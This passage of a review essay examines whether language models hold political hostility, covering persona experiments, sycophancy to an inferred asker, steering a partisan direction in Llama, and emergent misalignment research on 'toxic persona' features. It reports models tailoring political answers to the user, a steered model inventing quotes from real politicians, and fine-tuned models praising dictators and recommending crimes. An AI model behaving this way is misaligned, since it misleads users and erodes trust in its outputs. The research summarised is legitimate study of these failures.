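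A follow-up on newer models more clearly distinguishes less warmth from hostility. In *Localized, unstable, and entangled*, Prama, Zimmerman and colleagues (2026) tested four models, from GPT-2 Small to Llama 3 8B, with prompts covering 165 identities, including political ones. Each model continued 75 matched pairs of "we" and "they" prompts for 30 tokens, and the researchers scored the text with a list of happy and unhappy words. The "we" text averaged between 0.22 and 0.23, and the "they" text between 0.12 and 0.17. A score above zero means that positive words outweigh negative ones, so even the "they" text was positive on balance.

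Prama and colleagues state that favouring "us" need not involve hostility to "them". They estimated which internal connections mattered most for positive "we" text and which mattered most for negative "they" text. The top 300 connections for each overlapped by 76 per cent in GPT-2 Small, but by only 33 per cent in Llama 3 8B. This suggests that the two tendencies may be partly separate, at least in some models, which a single "us versus them" score would not show.

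### Chatbots with a political persona

One way to make "they" refer to a political group is to give the model a political identity. Prama, Zimmerman and colleagues (2025) tried this in *Us-vs-Them bias in Large Language Models* with GPT-4.1, Grok 3, DeepSeek 3.1, Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1. They collected "We are" and "They are" sentences from each model in its default setting, then told it to consider itself a conservative or a liberal in US politics.

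GPT-4.1 scored every sentence from 0 (no bias) to 100 (extreme favouritism or hostility). "They are people with different opinions, and that's okay" scored 10, for example, and "They are lazy and don't contribute to society" scored 80. This is closer to a measure of hostility than a positive or negative label. For four of the models, the average scores for "They are" sentences were:

| Model | No political persona | Liberal persona | Conservative persona |
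|---|---:|---:|---:|
| DeepSeek 3.1 | 60.5 | 69.7 | 76.8 |
| GPT-4.1 | 45.2 | 68.6 | 87.2 |
| Grok 3 | 60.4 | 73.4 | 82.3 |
| Llama 3.1 | 63.6 | 91.4 | 94.7 |

Both personas raised the scores in all four models, and the conservative persona raised them more. Liberal personas were generally at least as warm towards their own side as conservative ones. In Llama 3.1, for instance, the liberal persona scored 92.2 for ingroup solidarity and the conservative persona 76.3.

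The scores without a persona are hard to believe. The researchers' scale gives "They are always trying to undermine our progress" a score of 55, so most of these models would on average produce more hostile sentences than that without any mention of politics. Yet the paper's sample of default sentences, from the similar model GPT-4o, includes "They are growing tomatoes in their backyard". In the default output, the words most closely associated with "they" were "lovely", "gorgeous" and "beautiful". The scoring instructions may partly explain the high scores, because under them a sentence also scores higher if it sorts people into groups or compares them, which it can do without contempt.

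The differences between personas are more plausible, but they depend on GPT-4.1 scoring both sides fairly. Prama and colleagues compared its scores with human scores for 500 sentences and found an average error of 12.6 points, which is larger than the gap between the conservative and liberal personas in every model in the table except GPT-4.1. A small gap can still be real, because averaging over many sentences cancels out random errors. But averaging would not cancel out a tendency to judge conservative language more harshly than equally hostile liberal language. GPT-4.1 also scored its own output. A panel of human judges from both parties would be a better test.

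The researchers also told each persona to write "They are" sentences "targeting" the other side. Hostility scores rose by an average of 9.1 per cent for liberal personas and 7.7 per cent for conservative ones. DeepSeek 3.1's scores rose the most, by 24.2 and 19.3 per cent respectively. "They" now clearly means political opponents, but telling a persona to target them more or less amounts to requesting an attack.

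One open model, OLMoE, scored much lower, at 12.7 for "they" sentences without a persona and 22.1 with a conservative one. Prama and colleagues attribute this to the absence of social media from its pretraining data. That may be right, but the data included a large general web crawl, which would also contain some political abuse. OLMoE also differs from the other models in size and design, so comparing them cannot isolate the effect of its data.

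### Rejecting the other party's values

Earlier experiments with assigned identities used opinion surveys. Dong, Chin and colleagues (2024), in *Persona Setting Pitfall*, told GPT-4o that it was a Republican who wanted fewer government services, or a Democrat who wanted more. The model then rated six statements of Republican values and six of Democratic values 100 times each, on a scale from −3 (strongly disagree) to +3 (strongly agree).

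With no assigned party, GPT-4o gave the Democratic statements an average rating of 2.43 and the Republican ones −1.53. When assigned the Republican Party, it lowered its rating of the Democratic statements by 2.97 points and raised its rating of the Republican ones by 2.43. When assigned the Democratic Party, it lowered its rating of the Republican statements by 1.02 points and raised its rating of the Democratic ones by 0.41. Dong and colleagues concluded that outgroup bias was at least as strong as ingroup bias.

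The limits of the scale explain most of the difference. GPT-4o already agreed so strongly with the Democratic statements that its rating could rise by only 0.57 points, whereas its rating of the Republican statements could fall by 1.47 points. When given a Democratic identity, it moved 72 per cent of the possible distance towards the Democratic statements and 69 per cent of the possible distance away from the Republican ones. When given a Republican identity, it moved 54 per cent of the possible distance towards its own party's values and 55 per cent away from the other party's. Measured this way, the two kinds of bias were about equally strong.

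The "outgroup bias" in *I Am Not Them* (2024) is political slant produced on instruction, not hostility. It also depends heavily on wording. One description of a Republican slightly raised agreement with liberal values, from 2.15 to 2.39, while one based on a dictionary definition lowered it to 0.83.

### Real partisans or caricatures?

A model with a political persona might be imitating how partisans talk, or how their opponents imagine them. If it is imitating what opponents imagine, that would undermine any conclusion that a conservative persona's hostility comes from conservatives or the texts they write.

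Kang, Moon and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Binding of Language Model Virtual Personas*, compared models with surveys of actual Democrats and Republicans. In one survey, people rated both parties on traits such as morality and intelligence. The researchers defined a "hostility gap" as the difference between a party's ratings from its own members and from its opponents. Among people, the gap was about 1.6 points for each party, more than two standard deviations.

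Kang and colleagues found that existing ways of giving a model a persona did not adequately reproduce differences in how partisans see each other. Base models did better after reading a long, consistent life story in the form of an interview, and across the surveys their answers came up to 87 per cent closer to the human ones. Base models therefore contain enough information to imitate partisan dislike quite accurately, but a bare label such as "Republican" does not elicit it well. The paper cites earlier work by Wang and colleagues in which models given demographic labels tended to sound like outsiders describing a group.

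Other experiments also suggest exaggeration. In *Synthetic Contact with AI Reduces Cross-Partisan Animosity* (2026), researchers asked a Democratic and a Republican bot the same questions about green products that they had asked 500 human partisans. Both bots gave more extreme answers than the people they represented. The answers concerned the environment, so they do not show that the bots were also more hostile, but they give reason to doubt that a persona's hostility matches that of real partisans.

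Assigning models to opposing parties does not always produce hostility either. *A Natural Language Agentic Approach to Study Affective Polarization* (2026) describes simulated conversations between Republican and Democratic characters, who rated each party on a feeling thermometer before and after talking. After political discussions, the Democratic characters rated Republicans an average of 6.04 points warmer, and the Republican characters rated Democrats 1.1 points warmer. Conversations about non-political topics produced similar results. Chatbots are trained to be agreeable, so two of them may get on better than two people would.

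Models do not simply mirror human hostility either when researchers name the parties without assigning one to the model. *A word association network methodology for evaluating implicit biases in LLMs* (2025) compared the emotions that people and three models associated with political groups. People linked anger, disgust, fear and sadness mainly to Republicans, and trust and joy to Democrats, whereas all three models expressed more trust towards Republicans.

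## Is predicting hostile text the same as being hostile?

A model that writes convincingly as an angry partisan must have learned how angry partisans write, but a novelist can know that too without being angry with anyone. To be hostile, a model would need a disposition, meaning a tendency to behave in a certain way across contexts, users and tasks. A model with a hostile disposition toward one party's voters would tend to disparage them even when summarising turnout figures or scoring job applications. The experiments with "They are" sentences cannot show whether a model has such a disposition, because they sampled its writing in only a few kinds of context.

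### An invented example

Suppose, with invented numbers, that partisans make up 10 per cent of the authors in a training collection. When politics comes up, a partisan writes a hostile line 40 per cent of the time, and everyone else does so 2 per cent of the time. A model that has learned these rates but has no clue about who is writing should give a hostile line a probability of

(0.10 × 0.40) + (0.90 × 0.02) = 0.058

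or 5.8 per cent.

The model then receives a prompt that is nine times likelier to come from a partisan than from anyone else. Before the prompt, the odds that the author was a partisan were 1 to 9. Bayes' rule multiplies those odds by nine, so the two types of author are now equally likely, and the probability of a hostile line is

(0.50 × 0.40) + (0.50 × 0.02) = 0.21

or 21 per cent. The model's knowledge has not changed, since partisans still write hostile lines 40 per cent of the time and other people 2 per cent. Only its estimate of who is writing has changed.

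This can also start by chance. If the prompt gives no clue about the author and the model happens to write a hostile line, that line becomes part of the text it continues. The probability that the author is a partisan rises from 10 to 69 per cent (0.040/0.058), and the probability of a second hostile line is about 28 per cent. One hostile line could therefore lead to several more that nobody asked for.

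Another model could write hostile lines 21 per cent of the time whatever the prompt. Both models would produce the same amount of abuse on the partisan-sounding prompt, so a test that used only that prompt would give them the same score. On a prompt that partisans almost never write, the first model's rate would drop to about 2 per cent, while the second model's would stay at 21.

Real authors do not fall into two types, and a network does not have to calculate these odds explicitly. But the example shows why the number of hostile sentences a model writes is weak evidence that it has a hostile disposition.

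### One model, many authors

*Role-Play with Large Language Models* (Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds, 2023) defends a view close to the first of these invented models. It argues that a chatbot plays a character, or more exactly that it keeps many possible characters open and narrows the range as the conversation goes on. The paper illustrates this with the game of 20 questions. A person answering the questions thinks of an object and sticks to it, while a chatbot without hidden notes only gives answers that fit its earlier ones, without choosing an object. If the user asks it to reveal the object and then regenerates the reply, it will sometimes name a different object that fits just as well.

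By the same reasoning, a chatbot that has written three contemptuous paragraphs about a party's voters need not have held any view of them at the start. Users have often coaxed chatbots into writing abuse. Shanahan and colleagues accept that this shows the base model can support unpleasant characters. But they reject the view, held by some people, that it reveals what the base model is really like, because they deny that the model has any authentic voice of its own.

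*Simulators* (2022), an essay by the pseudonymous writer janus, compares using a predictive model as an agent to hiring an agnostic politician to endorse hardline beliefs. The politician can do it convincingly, but could argue for the opposing party just as easily. The essay also proposes that a model trained to predict text can simulate characters with any goals, so a character's goals are poor evidence about the model. The persona tests by Prama and colleagues fit this quite well, because the same models became more hostile with either a liberal or a conservative persona.

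Shanahan and colleagues limit their argument to base models and say it is unclear how fine-tuning affects it. This is a large gap, because most people use chatbots whose post-training is meant to make one character much more likely than the rest.

### The assistant as a selected character

Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) argue in *The Persona Selection Model*, an essay on Anthropic's research blog, that pretraining teaches a model to simulate many personas, based on the real people, fictional characters and AI systems in its training text. Post-training then selects and refines one of them, which they call the Assistant. They think it is risky to attribute beliefs or values to the network but sensible to attribute them to the Assistant, much as readers do with a character in a novel.

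They also discuss a stricter view, on which fine-tuning works like the prompt in the invented example. Each training example is evidence about what sort of author would write it, and training on the example makes that sort of author more probable. Contemptuous answers on one topic could therefore make a chatbot more contemptuous on others. (This is one explanation of emergent misalignment, the broad bad behaviour that can follow narrow training.)

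Marks and colleagues think the stricter view goes somewhat too far, and one of their experiments shows why. They gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 a text in which a user says a coin toss will decide the model's next task. Heads meant a simple probability question, and tails meant a script for poisoning a city's water supply. The text broke off just before the result, so the model had to continue the *user's* words. It wrote "heads" 88 per cent of the time and "tails" 1 per cent. Across 50 variants, with different tasks and with heads and tails swapped, the model systematically favoured the result that led to its preferred task. Its base model typically gave each result a probability of around 50 per cent.

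A network that only predicted what users write should not favour heads. Marks and colleagues suggest several explanations, including that the network has acquired preferences of its own and that the Assistant's traits affect everything the network writes. They do not choose between the explanations and are unsure how complete their account is. On either of these two, a chatbot can have fairly stable traits. Contempt for a party's voters could be one of them if post-training selected a contemptuous character, although developers generally try to select a polite one.

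### When does a pattern count as an attitude?

Some philosophers think a stable enough pattern of behaviour is an attitude. Schwitzgebel (2013) argues in *A Dispositional Approach to the Attitudes* that having an attitude mainly means being apt to act and react in the ways ordinary people regard as typical of it. The 2012 draft of the paper applies this account to resenting someone, being angry with someone and hating jazz, so it would presumably cover hostility to a political party.

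Whether a language model could be hostile depends partly on which dispositions hostility requires. *AI Wellbeing* (2025) distinguishes "narrow" accounts of mental states, which require only dispositions to behave and to form other mental states, from "wide" accounts, which also require dispositions to have conscious experiences. On a narrow account, a model could be hostile without feeling anything. The paper finds that almost all the theories it examines would allow language agents, programs built around a language model, to have beliefs and desires.

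It is also unclear what would hold the hostile attitude. Chalmers, in *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, suggests that people who chat with a model are talking to a "quasi-agent" with quasi-beliefs and quasi-desires, and that this quasi-agent is tied to a conversation thread. On that view, the quasi-agent in one conversation could be hostile while those in thousands of other conversations with the same model were not.

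Smolin and Wilder (2026) address part of this debate empirically in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*. They asked models 16 questions about each of several hundred cases, such as whether a patient has kidney disease. Some questions asked for a probability, while others asked for a decision or offered a bet. They then checked whether a single number per case, standing for the strength of the model's belief, could predict answers they had held back. This number ranked the held-back answers correctly about 80 to 95 per cent of the time for the most capable models, and much less often for weak ones.

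The researchers also had two models reason about the same case several times and asked for a probability after each round. About half of the variation in the answers depended on which line of reasoning the model had followed. Beliefs therefore seem to depend partly on the model and partly on the conversation. None of the questions was about hostility, but the method would be suitable for studying it. If one number for "dislike of Republicans" could predict how a model summarises a speech, scores a CV and continues a story, that would be good evidence of a disposition.

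### The comparison with implicit bias

People can also act on associations they reject. In *Acting Contrary to Our Professed Beliefs*, Schwitzgebel discusses an "implicit racist", someone who sincerely endorses racial equality but whose automatic reactions, decisions and spontaneous remarks do not fit it. He regards this as an in-between case, in which it would be wrong either to simply say that the person believes in equality or to deny it. A chatbot would look similar from the outside if it professed respect for both parties' voters but scored one side's job applicants lower.

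The similarity between chatbots and people has limits. A person's sincere rejection of a prejudice is evidence of how they will act, because it usually guides at least their deliberate choices. A chatbot may say it treats everyone fairly only because post-training taught it to make such statements. Its apparent attitude may also depend on the text of the current conversation, whereas people carry their associations from one conversation to the next.

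How widely an association affects reasoning also matters. *Implicit attitudes and moral responsibility* accepts that implicit biases are more than bare associations, but argues that they fall short of beliefs because they do not support inference generally enough. A model that insults a party's voters in an imitation forum thread, but reasons about them normally elsewhere, would fall short of believing the insults for much the same reason.

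### Four tests

The 2026 paper *Functional Emotion Without Character* argues that outputs people approve of are not enough to show what a model values. The model's dispositions must also stay stable when researchers alter the input, test the model in unfamiliar situations or change the incentives. The table applies this idea to political hostility.

| Test | Result expected from a hostile disposition | Result expected from a changing estimate of the author |
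|---|---|---|
| Stability across askers | Similar hostility whoever asks | More hostility when the asker sounds partisan |
| Resistance to counter-cues | Hostility persists when the prompt points the other way | Hostility fades or changes target |
| Transfer to unrelated tasks | Hostility affects summaries, rankings and scores | Hostility stays in text that resembles a political quarrel |
| Internal cause | A feature is active by default, and removing it reduces hostility across tasks | A feature is active only when the text is partisan |

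No single result would be decisive. Someone who despises the other party may still be polite to its members' faces, so a model whose tone changes with the asker could still have a hostile disposition. A model could also seem stable because post-training has made it very likely to imitate one author, and a strong enough prompt might still make it imitate another. The most informative test is probably whether hostility transfers to tasks that involve no quarrel, because there is no obvious reason why imitating a quarrel would affect them.

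The hate-speech detectors that Feng and colleagues trained picked up slant from partisan text but not contempt, because the researchers had filtered the text. The coin-toss experiment could be adapted to test hostility more directly. Heads could lead to a thank-you letter for one party's volunteers, and tails to the same letter for the other's. A chatbot that consistently favoured one result would be showing a partisan preference without being asked for its opinion.

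### Changing who asks

In *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor*, Törnberg and Schimmel (2026) tested whether models' political slant, rather than their hostility, stayed the same across askers. In April 2026 they put three political questionnaires to six models, including GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and DeepSeek-R1, and collected 30,990 responses. Their main comparison used 500 questions from Pew Research Center polls that Democrats and Republicans had answered very differently.

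When the prompt contained nothing about the asker, the models' answers were closer to those of Democrats on 70 to 77 per cent of the questions. When the prompt began with the sentence "As a conservative Republican, I want your view on the following question", the share fell to between 14 and 43 per cent, a drop of 28 to 62 percentage points depending on the model. When the sentence described the asker as a progressive Democrat, the share rose by only 10 to 17 points, to between 85 and 93 per cent.

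Much of this imbalance arises because a model that already sides with Democrats on three quarters of the questions has little room to move left. At the midpoints of the reported ranges, the progressive sentence moved the models about 58 per cent of the remaining distance to the top of the scale, and the conservative sentence moved them about 61 per cent of the distance to the bottom. By this rough measure, the two sentences had about the same effect. On a finer measure, which compares the whole spread of answers, the shift to the right was still eight times as large. But that measure is also limited, because a single answer from a model can never match the spread of answers in a party whose members disagree.

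Törnberg and Schimmel point out that the models that leaned furthest left at the start also moved furthest right for the conservative asker (a correlation of 0.80) and moved least for the progressive one (−0.79). They take this as a sign that the models were adjusting to the asker and had no fixed ideology. The evidence for this is weak, because with six models a correlation of 0.80 is compatible with a true value anywhere from about zero to 0.98, and a model that starts further left has more room to move right anyway.

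The large shift is better evidence, and it did not come from random variation, because the models usually chose the same answer when the researchers repeated a question under the same conditions. The models' answers therefore varied between askers but were steady for any one of them. Shanahan and colleagues describe a similar pattern in a chatbot that plays a deceptive character, which may be consistent in one context but has to tell different listeners different things.

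### Is the usual asker neutral?

Törnberg and Schimmel also suspect that the usual test prompt implies a left-leaning asker. If so, part of the measured slant would be sycophancy, which means adjusting answers to what the user seems to want. They asked the models which answer the asker hoped to hear on the 30 most partisan questions. With no information about the asker, the models picked the Democratic answer 75 per cent of the time, compared with 87 per cent for the progressive asker and 19 per cent for the conservative one. When the models were asked to describe the unknown asker, 94 per cent of their replies mentioned a researcher, pollster or someone similar.

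But the models placed this asker almost exactly in the political middle rather than on the left, with an average rating of 3.9 on a scale from 1 (very liberal) to 7 (very conservative). A model's guess about which answer the asker wants may also just reflect the answer it would give anyway. The results for other askers don't suggest a large hidden bias either. Answers to "an ordinary American" and to a retiree were slightly further right than answers when no asker was specified, and answers to a student were about the same. These shifts were tiny compared with the effect of the conservative sentence.

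Törnberg and Schimmel concede that the left lean under the usual prompt is real. They do not claim it would disappear under a neutral prompt, which they think is hard to define. They also accept that instruction-following probably explains part of the shift. The sentence "As a conservative Republican, I want your view" is ambiguous and could also be a request to answer like a conservative Republican.

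The study is strong evidence against a completely fixed slant, but weaker evidence that the models have no slant of their own. It does not show whether a chatbot also becomes ruder about Democrats when a Republican asks.

### Newer models and smaller cues

Later models also adjust their answers to the user. *Framing the Narrative* (Macmillan-Scott, Jacobs and colleagues, 2026) tested ten models, including GPT-6 Luna and Claude Haiku 5.5, on issues in the United States, Britain and Australia. In one part of the study, the researchers gave the models short biographies of invented users. On a five-point scale, answers to liberal and conservative users differed by 0.61 points for Claude Haiku 5.5 and 0.68 for GPT-6 Luna. For the open-weight models, which anyone can download, the difference was between 0.83 and 1.48 points. A user's race, gender, age and education affected the answers far less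 than a stated ideology did.

Macmillan-Scott and colleagues also changed only the political vocabulary of a question, for example from "undocumented migrants" to "illegal immigrants". The open-weight models changed sides in 16.9 per cent of paired questions, and the three closed models in 4.2 per cent. The closed models differed widely in the multiple-choice version, where GPT-6 Luna changed sides in 20.9 per cent of pairs and Claude Haiku 5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite in at most 0.9 per cent. Resistance to counter-cues therefore varies by model, and a model can resist loaded words but still adjust to a user who states an ideology.

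Few people state their party before asking a chatbot a question. The Algorithms+Elections Project's *What does ChatGPT say about the election?* (2026), a preliminary report from Princeton University, studies something closer to ordinary use. In the last days before the November 2026 midterm elections, 160 people in five American states asked ChatGPT election questions through their own accounts. Each person asked every question twice with the chatbot's memory of earlier conversations on and twice with it off. Two AI models then rated the slant of the answers on a seven-point scale, without being told which answers had drawn on memory.

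With memory on, ChatGPT's answers moved toward the user's party by an average of 0.10 standard deviations. The slant of answers with and without memory differed by about 0.1 points more on the seven-point scale than chance variation between repeated answers would explain. ChatGPT recommended a candidate outright in 2 of 576 answers about how to vote. The Algorithms+Elections Project found no substantial difference in tone, which suggests that the chatbot was not noticeably harsher about the opposing party when it knew more about the user.

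This shift is far smaller than the one Törnberg and Schimmel found, but the two studies used different questions and measures, so their figures aren't directly comparable. Memory also gives weaker and messier clues than a declared party, and ChatGPT may have had standing instructions to stay neutral. The average could also hide larger individual changes. When a Democrat in Michigan who cared most about protecting democracy asked about the Senate race, the judges rated one answer 0 with memory off and another −3 with memory on, the most pro-Democratic score possible.

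### A partisan direction inside a model

The remaining test concerns causes inside the network. In *The Amplifying Mirror*, Tam (2026) looked for such a cause in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, a small chatbot whose internal workings researchers can inspect. The model processes text in 32 successive layers, each of which represents a piece of text as a list of 4,096 numbers. Tam ran 190,491 tweets by members of Congress through the model and trained a simple classifier on each layer's numbers to tell Republicans' tweets from Democrats'.

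The classifier has one weight for each number in the list, and these weights define a direction. The further a tweet's numbers lie along this direction, the more Republican the classifier rates the tweet. At layer 18, a randomly chosen Republican tweet lay further along it than a randomly chosen Democratic one 94.5 per cent of the time. When Tam asked the model which party a tweet's author belonged to, it was right only 64.4 per cent of the time, partly because many tweets contain no political clue.

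Tam then changed the numbers while the model was writing. To remove the partisan component, one subtracts the part of the list that lies along the direction:

h′ = h − (h · w)w

Here h is the original list, w is the direction (scaled to a length of 1) and h · w measures how far h extends along w. In a two-number example, if h is (3, 4) and w is (1, 0), the result is (0, 4). To steer the model toward one party, Tam moved h along w or against it by 15 to 30 per cent of h's overall size.

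Steering changed the text in the expected direction on many of the 150 prompts. After the opening "Medicare for All would", steering left produced a passage about fairer and more effective care, and steering right produced the phrase "a nightmare for taxpayers". The steered model also attributed invented statements to real politicians, usually from the side it was steered toward. Answers to some questions without an explicit political subject changed too. Asked for good places to move to, the model suggested Austin, Portland, Denver and Seattle when steered left, and Oklahoma City, Omaha and other cheaper cities when steered right. Its advice on cars and home energy hardly changed.

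Removing the direction did not make the model neutral. The prompt "Medicare for All would" now led to a conservative answer, while the answer on repealing Obamacare still leaned left. Tam suggests that a single direction may not capture everything the model represents about partisanship, or that later layers may restore some of what was removed.

### Why the direction is not yet an attitude

Tam's experiment shows that the model represents partisanship and that this representation can change what it writes. A good predictor of political text would need such a representation even if it had no political bias, because a tweet's likely next words depend on the author's party. Tam could use the representation to push the model's output toward either side, and chose which. The results do not show which way the model leans without intervention, or whether that lean persists across users and tasks.

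*Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (2025) argues that to understand a system, researchers need to know both the propositions it represents and its attitudes toward them. A model could represent the same sentence, such as "Democrats are ruining the country", as something it accepts, something Republicans often write, or a claim a user has asked it to check. In *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, Goldstein and Levinstein likewise treat internal representations and dispositions to act as separate aspects of the question.

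*Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (Herrmann and Levinstein, 2024) proposes four conditions for an internal representation to count as belief-like: accuracy, coherence, uniformity and use. Tam's direction meets the use condition reasonably well, since changing it changes the output. It meets uniformity less well, because steering affected only some subjects and removing the direction had uneven results. Accuracy is hard to apply to hostility, which is not simply true or false, but the other three conditions would also apply to an attitude.

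Tam concludes that the model adjusts its answers to what it infers about the user's politics. That may be true and would fit what Törnberg and Schimmel found, but Tam classified tweets by their authors and did not vary who was asking. A direct test would give the model the same question from a Republican and a Democrat, measure the change along the direction, and check whether cancelling that change makes the two answers alike.

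Partisanship is also different from hostility. Tam broke the layer's activity into 32,768 smaller features, and one of the ten most heavily weighted responded to high-conflict rhetoric from both parties. Of the 30 tweets that activated it most, 16 came from one party and 14 from the other. Tam treats this feature as hard to interpret and did not steer it separately. It may be more relevant to hostility than the partisan direction is, because a model could represent conflict separately from party. If the feature were active while the model scored job applications, and removing it made the scores fairer, that would be much stronger evidence of a hostile disposition.

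### Prediction and repair

Whether a model is predicting hostile text or is itself hostile affects where testers should expect to find hostility. If the hostility depends on the model's estimate of who is writing, it will appear mostly when the prompt resembles partisan text, such as a pasted forum thread or a long conversation that has turned hostile, and a few polite questions would miss it. If the model has a hostile disposition, testers should also find traces of it in tasks that contain no political argument, and it should depend less on who is asking.

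This distinction also affects what a repair can achieve. In the invented example, suppose post-training reduces the estimated share of partisan authors from 10 to 1 per cent. With no clue about the author, the rate of hostile lines falls from 5.8 to 2.4 per cent. But a prompt that is 99 times likelier to come from a partisan than from another author would raise the rate to 21 per cent again, because the model can still predict how partisans write. Removing that ability would prevent this, but might make the model worse at recognising abuse or explaining why a post is offensive. If the model instead had a hostile disposition, an instruction to be courteous might clean up its wording but leave its scores of job applicants as unfair as before.

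The distinction makes no difference to the person harmed. Shanahan and colleagues note that if a chatbot tricks a user into sending real money, learning that it was only playing a role is little consolation. Similarly, if an applicant loses an interview because a model marked down volunteers for one party, the loss is the same whether the model had a lasting bias or was briefly imitating a biased recruiter.

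## Can training on hostile text make a model hostile in general?

Fine-tuning a chatbot on bad examples from one narrow subject can make it behave badly on subjects the examples never mention. Betley and colleagues reported this effect in 2025 and called it emergent misalignment, where "misaligned" means behaving in harmful ways that developers try to prevent. If hostile political text has a similar effect, a chatbot fine-tuned on contempt for one party's voters could become abusive or unfair in tasks unrelated to politics.

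### Insecure code and the security course

Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 ordinary requests for Python code, paired with answers that contained security holes. When they then asked the model about other subjects, it praised dictators and recommended crimes, according to Nadaf (2026) in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*. *In-Training Defenses against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models* (2025) reports that the model also expressed racist and sexist views, and that the effect was much weaker in smaller models.

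Most of the answers were still normal. Betley and colleagues judged 20 per cent of the answers misaligned on eight questions they had selected, and 6 per cent on 48 questions they had fixed in advance.

The control experiment used nearly identical insecure code but changed the requests so that the user wanted it for a security course. Fine-tuning on this version produced little broad misalignment, so the code alone could not explain the effect. The new requests had changed the apparent intent of whoever wrote the answers.

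Marks and colleagues discuss one explanation, that the model picks up the kind of author the text implies. In an example with invented numbers, a model starts by giving a 1 per cent probability to a malicious author. A malicious author hides a security hole in 80 per cent of answers, and an honest one leaves a hole by mistake in 5 per cent. Each insecure answer then multiplies the odds of a malicious author by 16, so the probability rises to about 14 per cent after one such answer and about 72 per cent after two. If the user has asked for insecure code, both authors would supply it, so the probability stays at 1 per cent.

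By the same reasoning, an insult is strong evidence of a contemptuous author when it answers a polite question about a party's voters, but much weaker evidence when it appears in a speech that a user requested for a fictional demagogue.

The control did not work in every model. When Nadaf fine-tuned a 14-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5 chatbot on the two sets of code, the models trained on the insecure set gave misaligned answers 1.8 to 5.2 per cent of the time, and those trained on the educational set 4.5 to 8.0 per cent. Nadaf did find that the first training step pushed the model slightly harder towards misaligned answers when the code had no innocent purpose, as expected, but the difference was only about 7 per cent of the push that both sets had in common.

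### The "toxic persona" in GPT-4o

In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) looked for the implied author inside the model. They first showed that the effect extended beyond code. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on wrong answers to 6,000 questions in one of eight subjects, such as health, law or car maintenance. Wrong answers in any one subject made the model broadly misaligned, but correct answers to the same questions did not.

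They then compared the model's internal activity before and after fine-tuning. They broke the activity of a middle layer into 2.1 million features, using a network trained on part of GPT-4o's pretraining data. They ran the same 44 test questions through both versions and ranked the features by how much their activity had increased. From the top 1,000, they picked the ten that most strongly changed the model's behaviour when turned up or down.

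The most powerful feature was one labeled "toxic persona". Turning it up in the original GPT-4o produced misaligned answers in the style of a comically evil character, and turning it down in the fine-tuned models suppressed their misalignment. Several of the other nine features related to sarcasm.

Wang and colleagues searched a public collection of web text for the passages that most activated the toxic persona feature, to find out what it represented. Most were toxic speech by morally dubious characters. The feature was also activated by prompts that tried to get round a chatbot's safety training by giving it a new persona.

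One explanation, close to the persona selection model, is that fine-tuning on bad answers strengthens a nasty character the model learned in pretraining, because this makes the bad answers easier to predict. It would also strengthen the character's other habits.

This is the clearest link so far between hostile writing in web text and broad bad behaviour, but the passages show only what activates the feature. To find out which documents created it, researchers would have to remove such passages from pretraining and check whether the feature still formed. The character is also a general villain, not tied to any party, so the result does not show that partisan abuse would strengthen it.

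Wang and colleagues also varied the share of bad examples. Misalignment appeared when 25 per cent of the health answers were wrong, but 75 per cent of the code examples had to be bad before it appeared. The toxic persona feature became more active when only 5 per cent of the answers were bad, although the test questions had not yet detected any misalignment. A few hostile answers in a fine-tuning set might therefore change a model before an ordinary test detects the change.

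Training the insecure-code model on about 120 examples of secure code was enough to reduce its misalignment score to 0.1 per cent, and a similar number of good health answers reduced it to 0.5 per cent. On a wider set of tests, some kinds of bad behaviour stayed above their original level. Still, if political hostility responds to training in the same way, ordinary post-training on polite answers would probably suppress most of it.

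### A persona that exists before fine-tuning

Nadaf tested whether the bad character is already in the model before anyone fine-tunes it. An unmodified Qwen 2.5 chatbot read the same answer twice, once after being told that the speaker was dangerously reckless and once after being told that the speaker was careful. Because the answer was identical, any difference in the model's internal activity came from the description of the speaker. Nadaf repeated this in four subjects and found that the differences lay along largely the same few directions, which together form a "persona subspace".

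Nadaf then fine-tuned the chatbot on bad advice while continually subtracting the part of its activity that lay in this subspace. Tam used the same operation to remove a single partisan direction, whereas Nadaf removed several directions at once. Without the subtraction, 27.7 per cent of the chatbot's answers to unrelated questions were misaligned, compared with none when the subspace was subtracted. Subtracting a randomly chosen subspace of the same dimension left the rate at 27.5 per cent.

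The reverse experiment used a chatbot that had never had bad fine-tuning. As Nadaf added more of the persona subspace to its activity, the share of misaligned answers rose from 0 to 0.3, 5.6, 19.8 and finally 45.4 per cent. Adding a random direction of equal strength had no such effect.

The two experiments are good evidence that narrow fine-tuning uses something already in the model. But the subtraction was imprecise. The chatbot also stopped giving the bad advice it was being trained to give, so Nadaf may have removed its ability to represent any bad character. And when Nadaf subtracted the subspace after fine-tuning instead, only about 36 per cent of the misalignment disappeared.

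Nadaf studied one model that had already been through post-training, so the results do not show when the persona formed. Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining*, searched for similar directions in copies of a 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 model saved at different points in its pretraining. A direction for an "evil" character, one who sets out to harm or manipulate people, was usable after only 0.22 per cent of pretraining. Adding that early direction to the finished chatbot still made its answers more evil.

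Moskvoretskii and colleagues also found a direction for "impolite", which they defined as a rude or hostile tone. This is closer to partisan abuse, though it has no particular target. Pretraining therefore seems to give models hostile characters that survive post-training in some form. But the researchers had to activate these characters artificially, so their experiment does not show that the characters influence a chatbot's normal answers.

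### Other explanations

Costa and Vicente (2026), in *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment*, propose that harmful fine-tuning also damages a model's ability to play different characters. They had four models answer a 30-item questionnaire about moral values as each of 100 personas, ten times per item. In GPT-4o, the share of answers at the extreme ends of the scale rose from 19 per cent to 73 per cent after fine-tuning on insecure code, and to 48 per cent after fine-tuning on secure code.

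The personas also became less consistent. A measure of how steadily each one repeated its answers fell by an average of 75 per cent after fine-tuning on insecure code and 60 per cent after fine-tuning on secure code, so much of the drop came from fine-tuning itself. The models did not do detectably worse on a general knowledge test.

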